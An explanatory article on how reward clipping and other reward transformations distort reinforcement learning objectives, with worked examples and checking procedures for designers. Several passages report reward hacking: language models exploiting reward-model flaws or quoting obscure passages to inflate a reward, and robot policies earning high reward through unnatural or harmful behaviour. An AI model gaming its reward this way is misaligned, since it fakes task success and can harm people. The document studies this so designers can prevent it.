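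### A score counter that starts again from zero

Asterix resets its score counter at a million, which produces an incorrect reward of about −1,000,000. For example, if the counter shows 999,800 and the player earns 500 points, the counter wraps around to 300, so the raw reward is −999,500 even though the player did well. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

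| Treatment | Reward for earning the 500 points |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | −999,500 |
| Clipping at −1 and 1 | −1 |
| Ignoring the reward | 0 |
| Adding back 1,000,000 | 500 |

Raw rewards give the agent a reason to stop scoring just short of a million points. If it earns 500 points at every tenth decision and γ is 0.99, its discounted future rewards total about 5,000, while the rollover would subtract nearly a million. With clipped rewards, the future total is about 10 and the rollover subtracts only 1, so the agent does better to keep scoring. The rollover still gives a clipped reward of −1 instead of the correct +1, but the error is only 2.

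Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring rewards below −1,000, because none of the 61 games they tested normally gives a reward that low. Adding back the million would be better because it recovers the true gain, but the designer has to know where the counter wraps.

The reported score still uses the raw rewards, so clipping doesn't correct flaws in it. When Toromanoff and colleagues first trained Rainbow on Asterix, its scores climbed to a million and then seemed to collapse to random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but it passed a million repeatedly before it died, and the score restarted from zero each time. A weaker agent could therefore have a higher reported score than a stronger one.

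### A speed penalty that overwhelms the task

*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* tested a cap on one part of the reward by training PPO agents on two simulated robotics tasks. In the first, the agent has to swing up and balance the Pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at only one joint. In the second, the agent has to move the Franka, a robot arm with seven joints, to a target posture and keep it there.

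The Pendubot's reward has a position term and a speed penalty:

reward = position term − β × (sum of the squared joint speeds)

The position term is 1 when both links are upright and −11 when both hang straight down. The weight β scales the penalty. With β = 1, a joint turning at 10 radians per second adds 100 to the penalty at each step, about eight times the full range of the position term. The capped version limits the sum of squared speeds to 4, so with β = 1 the penalty never exceeds 4. It does not clip the position term or the total reward.

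The researchers tested each policy from 128 fixed starting conditions or targets and measured the longest time it stayed in a success zone without leaving. For the Pendubot, both links had to be within about 9° of upright and both joints had to move slower than 0.5 radians per second. The zone was the same for every training reward, so the results can be compared across rewards.

The cap clearly helped on both tasks at β = 1. The table comes from only one of the five training runs at that weight. In that run, the researchers also measured how accurately the value network predicted returns.

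| Task | Speed penalty | Time in success zone | Average return target | Mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendubot | None | 6.87 s | 32 | 320 |
| Pendubot | Full | 0.018 s | −928 | 26,500,000 |
| Pendubot | Capped | 5.72 s | −245 | 1,040 |
| Franka | None | 14.58 s | 94.5 | 0.495 |
| Franka | Full | 0.008 s | −819 | 1,090 |
| Franka | Capped | 9.46 s | −99 | 149 |

The researchers attribute the benefit to smaller errors in the value network, and the Pendubot results support this explanation. With the full penalty, the most negative return target averaged about 3 million in size, compared with 1,150 with the cap. Minimising squared errors gives such rare targets enormous weight. The cap reduced the error about 25,000-fold, whereas smaller returns alone would have reduced it only about 14-fold, judging by the average return.

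The explanation fits the Franka less well. The typical value error was about 33 with the full penalty, or 4% of the average return, and about 12 with the cap, or 12% of the average return. The capped agent succeeded even though its network was less accurate relative to the size of its returns. The full penalty may have failed on this task mainly because it discouraged movement too much. The researchers note that agents with large penalties can approach the target too slowly or stall before reaching it.

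The cap doesn't change the speed penalty where the agent needs precise control. Inside the Pendubot's success zone, the squared speeds add up to less than 0.5, well below the cap of 4. Clipping the whole reward to between −1 and 1 would have been much worse. Even without a speed penalty, if both links leaned by the same angle, the reward would stay at −1 until they were within 48° of upright, so the agent would get no credit for most of the swing.

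However, removing the speed penalty worked better than capping it on both tasks. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* argues that the position term already rewards braking, because an agent that overshoots the target earns less on later steps. Across all five runs, agents trained without the penalty stayed in the success zone for an average of 7.00 seconds on the Pendubot and 14.86 seconds on the Franka.

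The penalty is useful when the position term leaves part of the robot's posture unspecified. In another version of the Franka task, the reward specified only the hand's position and orientation. The hand reached its target, but the other joints kept moving, and the arm met the speed requirement on only 9% of steps, compared with 76% when the reward specified the full posture. Adding a speed penalty with β = 0.001 fixed the problem and raised the average time in the success zone to 15.13 seconds. A designer can therefore reduce a penalty's weight instead of capping it, which still penalizes very fast movement more than moderately fast movement.

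### Why high predicted rewards are unreliable

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that has learned to predict how good an answer is. Its errors matter most at high scores because training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, which include both good answers and overrated ones. The reward model may also have learned from few answers like these, since training gradually moves the language model away from the kinds of answers in the reward model's training data.

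Suppose a language model can give 1,000 different answers. Of these, 890 are worth 5 points each and 100 are worth 10 each, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 10 are worthless, but the reward model gives each of them 50 points because they exploit a flaw in it. The table shows which answers get the highest score under different caps.

| Cap | Answers with the highest score | Their average true worth |
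|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 110 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5.5 |

A cap of 10 helps because correct scores never exceed 10. A cap of 20 still gives the worthless answers the highest reward, and a cap of 5 gives ordinary and excellent answers the same reward. Even the best cap rewards excellent and worthless answers equally, so it removes the incentive to prefer the worthless ones but doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

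Predicted rewards are also unreliable when the reward model is still learning. In one task from *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, an agent looked at small parts of an image so that the network supplying its rewards could recognise a digit. When the rewards came from a fully trained network instead, the agent learned faster and the system recognised digits more accurately.

One reward formula in that study uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, which exaggerates errors in small probabilities. If the network estimates 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the logarithmic reward falls by 4.6, while a reward equal to the probability falls by only 0.0099. A designer can avoid some extreme rewards by changing the formula. The researchers recommend combining a linear formula with clipping.

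### Bounded rewards for language models

*LongR* provides evidence for an upper limit. It trains a language model to answer questions about long documents and rewards it for quoting useful passages. A separate, fixed model measures how hard each quoted passage is to predict, with and without the question and document. The reward is the proportion by which they reduce the difficulty:

reward = 1 − (difficulty with them ÷ difficulty without them)

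If the difficulty falls from 4 to 1, the reward is 0.75. The reward can never exceed 1.

The researchers also tried using the reduction itself as the reward, which would be 3 in this example and has no upper limit. They report that the model tended to exploit this reward by quoting needlessly long or obscure passages, which were hard to predict without the document. A third version gave 1 if the proportion exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise, which discards size much as sign clipping does. The table shows scores for models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts.

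| Reward for quotations | 8 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.80% | 30.42% |
| Reduction in difficulty, no upper limit | 32.41% | 31.61% |
| 1 or 0, depending on a threshold | 34.10% | 33.95% |
| Proportional reduction, at most 1 | 36.23% | 35.44% |

Both bounded rewards did better than the unbounded one, and the version that preserved differences in size did best. The upper limit may not be the only reason, because dividing by the original difficulty also reduces the advantage of quoting obscure passages.

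The proportional reward has no lower limit, and it can become extreme when a passage is already easy to predict, because the formula then divides by a small number. If the difficulty rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the passage is still easy to predict, but the reward is 1 − 10 = −9. A correct answer in the right format earns only 3 points, so a single quotation could outweigh it.

The gain of 0.75 percentage points from limiting this reward to at least −1 is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The same unclipped model scored between 35.79% and 37.77% when tested with three random seeds. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the lower limit helped.

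Clipping also made little difference in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is log(D/(1 − D)), where D is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a token, a word or part of a word, belongs to good reasoning. A small increase in D, from 0.99 to 0.9999, doubles the reward from 4.6 to 9.2. The researchers clip the reward to prevent unstable updates.

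Other parts of the method may have made clipping unnecessary. The researchers updated the classifier three times for each update of the language model and trained it on a mixture of old and new answers. They also averaged the token rewards in each answer and standardised the averages across several answers to the same question. Standardising removes the overall scale of the rewards, but a few extreme tokens can still affect which answer scores highest.

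Clipping also can't correct a classifier that misjudges ordinary reasoning. With a reward for every token, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% of school mathematics problems, compared with 70.1% when it learned by imitating expert solutions and 85.8% when the reward came from a single judgement at the end of each answer. The researchers attribute the instability of token-by-token rewards to the classifier's mistakes.

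Even so, the token-by-token reward was useful for choosing between finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the share of problems solved from 38.4% to 55.7%. A reward model can therefore be useful for ranking a small set of answers even if training on its scores gives poor results.

Chen and colleagues limit changes in a progress score to 0.3. This limit is harder to justify as a correction, because the score always lies between 0 and 1 and so its changes can't be extreme. Clipping can also stop the changes from cancelling when an agent undoes and repeats its work, so the researchers don't claim that the clipped reward preserves the best policy. They note that discounting and normalisation can have the same effect. A language model decides which requirements each step meets or breaks, so the limit could still reduce the damage from a single wrong judgement.

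### Is a limit harmless if the best action never reaches it?

Designers sometimes argue that clipping can't change the best action if that action's reward lies within the limits. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, make this argument about a language model that rates research papers from 1 to 10. They train it so that its ratings match a target based on later citations. The target is the number of citations divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10. The reward is

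10 − 1.8 × (distance between the rating and the target)

plus a bonus of 4 if the model gives at least 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations. The researchers clip the result to between 1 and 14. No reward can exceed 14, so only the lower limit has any effect, and it applies when a rating misses its target by more than 5 points. They argue that clipping leaves the best policy unchanged because a rating close to the target earns about 10.

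The argument is correct for a single choice with a known outcome. If the best rating earns 10 and every other rating earns less, clipping at 1 can't raise any of the others to 10.

It can fail when the outcome is uncertain. The language model is given only the paper, not its future citations. Suppose papers of a certain kind have a 40% chance of 5 citations, a 25% chance of 25 and a 35% chance of 100. The targets for these three outcomes are then 1, 5 and 10.

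| Rating | Raw reward for each target (1, 5, 10) | Expected raw reward | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2.8, −6.2 | 2.53 | 5.05 |
| 5 | 2.8, 10, 1 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 10 | −6.2, 1, 10 | 1.27 | 4.15 |

A rating of 5 is best under the raw reward. Clipping leaves its reward unchanged in all three cases but raises the reward for the other two ratings by reducing the penalty for a large error. As a result, a rating of 1 has the highest clipped reward in the table and a rating of 5 has the lowest.

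Even when outcomes are certain, a lower limit on rewards can change the best choice over several steps. Suppose one plan earns 0.2 on each of three steps and another earns 1, 1 and −50. Without discounting, the first plan totals 0.6 and the second totals −48. Clipping at −1 and 1 leaves the first total at 0.6 but raises the second to 1.

A lower limit on the reward can also remove information the agent needs to find the best action. Rasool and colleagues generate four ratings for each paper and train the model on the differences between the ratings' rewards. If the target is 1 and the ratings are 7, 8, 8 and 9, the raw rewards are −0.8, −2.6, −2.6 and −4.4, so the model can learn that 7 is the best of the four. After clipping, all four rewards are 1, so the model learns nothing from them.

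The researchers say they clip rewards to keep negative ones from dominating early training. But their method already subtracts the average of the four rewards and divides by their standard deviation, so a group of large negative rewards would not dominate merely because of their magnitude.

An upper limit without a lower one is safer. If the best policy never earns a reward above the limit, its expected return stays the same. The limit can only lower the returns of other policies, so the best policy remains the best. This holds even when outcomes are uncertain and the task has many steps. Clipping in Bowling does not meet this condition because the best policy regularly earns rewards far above 1.

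## How should a designer choose and check a reward transformation?

A designer can catch many harmful transformations before training by checking whether the raw and transformed rewards rank a few ways of doing the task in the same order. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Write down how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another.
2. Rank a few sample trajectories by hand. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task.
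3. Calculate the raw and transformed return of each trajectory.
4. Compare the rankings.
5. To control reward size, prefer rescaling the rewards or normalising the learning targets to clipping.
6. Log the raw return throughout training.
7. Watch what the agent does as well as its scores.

For example, a delivery robot might earn 5 for each delivery, and lose 500 for each collision and 0.1 for each step on which it moves. Each reward arrives on a separate step, and the returns below ignore discounting.

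### Exchange rates

Under the robot's rewards, one collision cancels out 100 deliveries, and one delivery cancels out 50 moving steps. The designer should ask whether these rates are right before thinking about how an algorithm will learn from the rewards.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer can add the outcomes up without choosing weights. Even some outcomes that seem to have no price can be measured this way. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per life. If one point is worth a dollar, the delivery robot's designer can check the penalty of 500 against the average cost of a collision.

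The table shows what several transformations do to the robot's exchange rates.

| | Raw rewards | Hard clipping at −1 and 1 | Sign clipping | Dividing by 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries that cancel out one collision | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Moving steps that one delivery pays for | 50 | 10 | 1 | 50 |

The designer can also work out how much risk the rewards allow. Suppose that in one shift the robot makes 30 deliveries and spends 1,000 steps moving. It earns 150 − 100 = 50 before any collisions, so driving earns more than standing still only if the robot averages fewer than 0.1 collisions per shift. If the people in the building would not accept one collision every ten shifts, the penalty is too small.

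Knox and colleagues call this break-even risk an indifference point and used it to check published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine they could assess gave a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score at least as well as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 do.

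### Comparing the rankings

Suppose the robot can drive fast, drive carefully or stand idle for a shift. Either way of driving takes 1,000 moving steps.

| Plan | Deliveries | Expected collisions | Raw return | Hard clipping | Dividing by 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 0.02 | 40 | −70.02 | 0.08 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 40 | 0.5 | −150 | −60.5 | −0.3 |

A designer who cares about safety would probably rank careful driving first and fast driving last, which matches the order of their raw returns. Under clipped rewards, idling has the highest return and careful driving the lowest, so a robot that learns well from them will stand still. Clipping reduces the total reward for 30 deliveries from 150 to 30 but leaves the total penalty for moving at 100. Each careful delivery takes about 33 steps, but its clipped reward offsets the penalty for only 10.

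Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a way to score the agreement between a person's ranking and a reward function's. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares trajectories in pairs:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the score.

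For the delivery robot, the clipped rewards preserve the designer's ranking for only one pair of behaviors, with idling above fast driving. The other two pairs are reversed and there are no ties, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. Dividing every reward by 500 gives a score of 1.

Ties lower the score less than reversals do. If a person ranks bowling throws that knock down ten pins, one pin and no pins from best to worst, clipping gives the first two the same reward. The score is then 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82, compared with 0.33 if clipping had reversed them.

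### Which trajectories to compare

A poor choice of trajectories can hide the problem. Suppose the designer compares a delivery after five moving steps, a robot that stays still, and a collision after five moving steps. The raw returns are 4.5, 0 and −500.5, and the clipped returns are 0.5, 0 and −1.5. Both sets of returns rank the trajectories in the same order, so the clipped rewards get a perfect score, even though a robot trained on them would learn to stand still for a whole shift. The sample needs to include trajectories of realistic length, and some in which the agent has to give up one good outcome for another.

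Chance can also mislead a designer who compares single shifts. A fast shift without a collision earns 100 and a careful one earns 50, so ranking two shifts that happened to avoid collisions would favour fast driving. Muslimani and colleagues therefore let people rank gambles over trajectories as well as single trajectories. In one of their examples, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0 and a crash has a return of −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, so it ranks above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car, but ranking only the three definite outcomes would not reveal that their preference differs from the ranking by average return.

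The sample doesn't always have to be large. In a small grid game, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. They also asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for this game. The participants chose the function that produced better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it.

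In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the score, and in 20% when they had not. The size of this difference is very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. The task was laborious even with the score, since practitioners who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

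### Choosing a transformation

Dividing by 500 keeps the robot's objective, but it makes a delivery worth 0.01 and a moving step −0.0002. A learning rate suited to rewards near 1 may be too low for rewards this small. The designer can raise the learning rate, or keep the raw rewards and normalise the learning targets with a method such as Pop-Art.

Compressing each reward with the logarithm from DQfD would not work here. It gives returns of about −27 for fast driving, −42 for careful driving and 0 for idling, which is the same wrong order that clipping produces.

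A designer who has to clip can calculate how wide the bounds must be. If clipping limits the collision penalty to L and leaves the other rewards alone, the returns are:

fast driving = 100 − 0.5L

careful driving = 50 − 0.02L

Careful driving ranks first only if L is above about 104, and fast driving falls below idling only if L is above 200. With a lower bound of −100, fast driving still scores 50 and careful driving 48. These thresholds depend on the estimated collision rates, so the designer should leave a wide margin. A tighter cap might be justified if large penalties usually came from sensor errors, but this robot's penalties come from real collisions.

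The designer should then check that the training code applies the intended transformation and no other. A simple test is to pass rewards of 5, 0, −0.1 and −500 through the code and print what reaches the learning algorithm. If a library also applies sign clipping, the printed values will be 1, 0, −1 and −1, even if the designer has divided the rewards by 500.

### Has learning failed, or is the objective wrong?

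A designer can often tell a learning failure from a wrong objective by plotting the raw and transformed returns together. If the transformed return rises while the raw return stalls or falls, the objective is probably wrong. If both stall, a learning failure is more likely.

If the delivery robot starts with a policy copied from careful drivers and then trains on clipped rewards, it might learn to drive faster and later learn to stop.

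| Stage of training | Clipped return | Raw return |
|---|---|---|
| Copies careful drivers | −70.02 | 40 |
| Drives fast | −60.5 | −150 |
| Stands idle | 0 | 0 |

The clipped return rises at every stage, so a designer who logged only that would think training had gone well. But the raw return is highest before training begins, which is when the robot is most useful.

The two curves don't always show whether a better policy would have a higher clipped return. Suppose the robot instead starts by driving at random and averages two deliveries and three collisions in 1,000 moving steps. Its raw return is −1,590 and its clipped return is −101. As it learns to stand still, both returns rise to 0 and stay there.

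A robot trained on correctly scaled rewards could also end up idle. While it drives badly, standing still is its best option, but if it stops moving it never learns to drive well. Knox and colleagues discuss this risk for large collision penalties and suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

To tell the two cases apart, the designer can run a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written program that drives carefully, and calculate its return under both sets of rewards.

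| Rewards in training | Return of the idle robot | Return of the careful reference | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 0 | −70.02 | Wrong objective |
| Divided by 500 | 0 | 0.08 | Learning failure |

In the first row, more training or a better algorithm won't help, because the robot already does better than the reference on the rewards it receives. In the second row, the rewards are right, and the designer should work on exploration or the starting policy.

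If no reference policy is available, the designer can compare the final agent with an earlier saved version. If the earlier version has a higher raw return but a lower transformed return, training has since made the agent worse at the original objective. The designer should compute both returns with the training discount factor, because otherwise a difference caused by discounting could look like an effect of clipping.

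Rare events make the raw return noisy. A careful robot has a collision about once in 50 shifts, so its raw return has a standard deviation of about 71 per shift. The designer would have to average about 50 shifts to estimate the mean of 40 to within about 10. Logging separate counts of deliveries, collisions and moving steps makes it easier to see what has changed.

The designer needs to log the raw return throughout training because the raw and transformed returns can rise together for a long time and then diverge. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found cases in which an agent's behaviour changed abruptly once it became capable enough, and its true reward fell sharply. According to Skalse, Howe and colleagues, the paper tested hand-made proxy rewards in nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. A short trial run in which both returns rise is therefore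 weak evidence that a transformation is safe.

### Watching what the agent does

The raw return can itself be a poor measure of what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but two of the researchers watched videos of the policies and judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

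A designer can also miss problems on video, where force, for example, is hard to see. In the same study, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters' judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for tasks that involved assisting a patient. The delivery robot's designer should therefore record impact speeds and near misses as well as watching it drive.

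### Why experts write faulty rewards

Ranking whole trajectories corrects a common mistake in reward design. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning expertise to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent had to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Of the experts, 53% submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

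Most of the experts (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each number seems reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 at every step.

Clipping can look harmless for the same reason. The delivery robot's clipped rewards of 1 for a delivery, −0.1 for a moving step and −1 for a collision are in the right order, so the designer sees the error only after adding up the rewards over a shift.

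Booth and colleagues also found that a reward function that works well in one set-up may work badly in another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and for each discount factor ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. This result comes from one small grid world, but it suggests that a designer should test a transformation such as clipping again after changing the algorithm or its settings.

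This is a particular problem because trial and error is so common. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Clipped rewards serve the second purpose. Knox and colleagues advise designers to keep the true reward separate from any shaping rewards and to report the return under both.

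### When the written reward is right

Clipping in the training code can change a reward that the designer wrote correctly, whereas most research on reward design deals with rewards that fail to express what the designer wants. A colleague reviewing the delivery robot's reward function would find nothing wrong with a penalty of 500, because the clipping happens in another file. The designer therefore has to check both the written formula and the values that reach the learning algorithm.

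This also makes clipping easier to check. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating reward functions apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It considers some of these impractical for driving because the domain is so complex. But a designer testing a transformation already has the raw reward to compare it with. The formula by Muslimani and colleagues can compare two reward functions directly, so a program could check thousands of trajectories without anyone ranking them. People still have to rank a few by hand to check that the raw reward is right.

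The delivery robot's raw and clipped rewards are hackable under the definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, because they rank fast and careful driving in opposite orders. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for avoiding hackability in this sense "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another definition. Under that definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under some reference policy but the best policy for the proxy earns less true return than the reference policy.

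The robot example also meets this definition if careful driving is the reference. Over the steps of a careful shift, the raw and clipped rewards have a correlation of about 0.38, so the clipped reward looks like a reasonable proxy. But the best policy under the clipped reward is to stand idle, which earns a raw return of 0 instead of 40. If fast driving were the reference, idling would raise the raw return from −150 to 0 and would not count as reward hacking. The choice of reference matters as much here as it does in diagnosing a learning failure.

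Skalse, Howe and colleagues recommend training on learned reward functions only in a safe and controlled setting, and validating the resulting policy before using it. The same precautions make sense for clipped rewards when mistakes could have serious consequences. The designer could train the delivery robot in simulation and test it on the raw reward before letting it drive near people.

### How to report clipping

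Castro recommends that researchers state how their code corresponds to the formal problem they claim to solve. Reinforcement learning papers usually describe that problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, starting conditions, rules for how the state changes, and a reward function. Clipping replaces the reward function, so the agent trains on a different problem from the one researchers use to evaluate it, and their report should describe both.

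"We clipped rewards" is too vague, because it could mean sign clipping or hard clipping, applied before or after the program adds up rewards from repeated actions. The table gives a fuller description for an example Atari agent.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward that defines the task | Change in the game score |
| Reward used in training | Sum over four frames, replaced by its sign |
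| Other clipping or normalisation | Temporal-difference errors clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 in training, 1 in evaluation |
| End of an episode | Loss of a life in training, end of the game in evaluation |
| Results | Raw score for each game |
| Software | Code, library versions and all settings |

Castro asks researchers to report the training and evaluation discount factors separately because the two usually differ. Researchers should also state what ends an episode, because library defaults differ. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL end an episode when the player loses a life, but Dopamine and Gymnasium do not.

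Researchers often don't fully describe the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving closely, and only one fully described all four. They had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.
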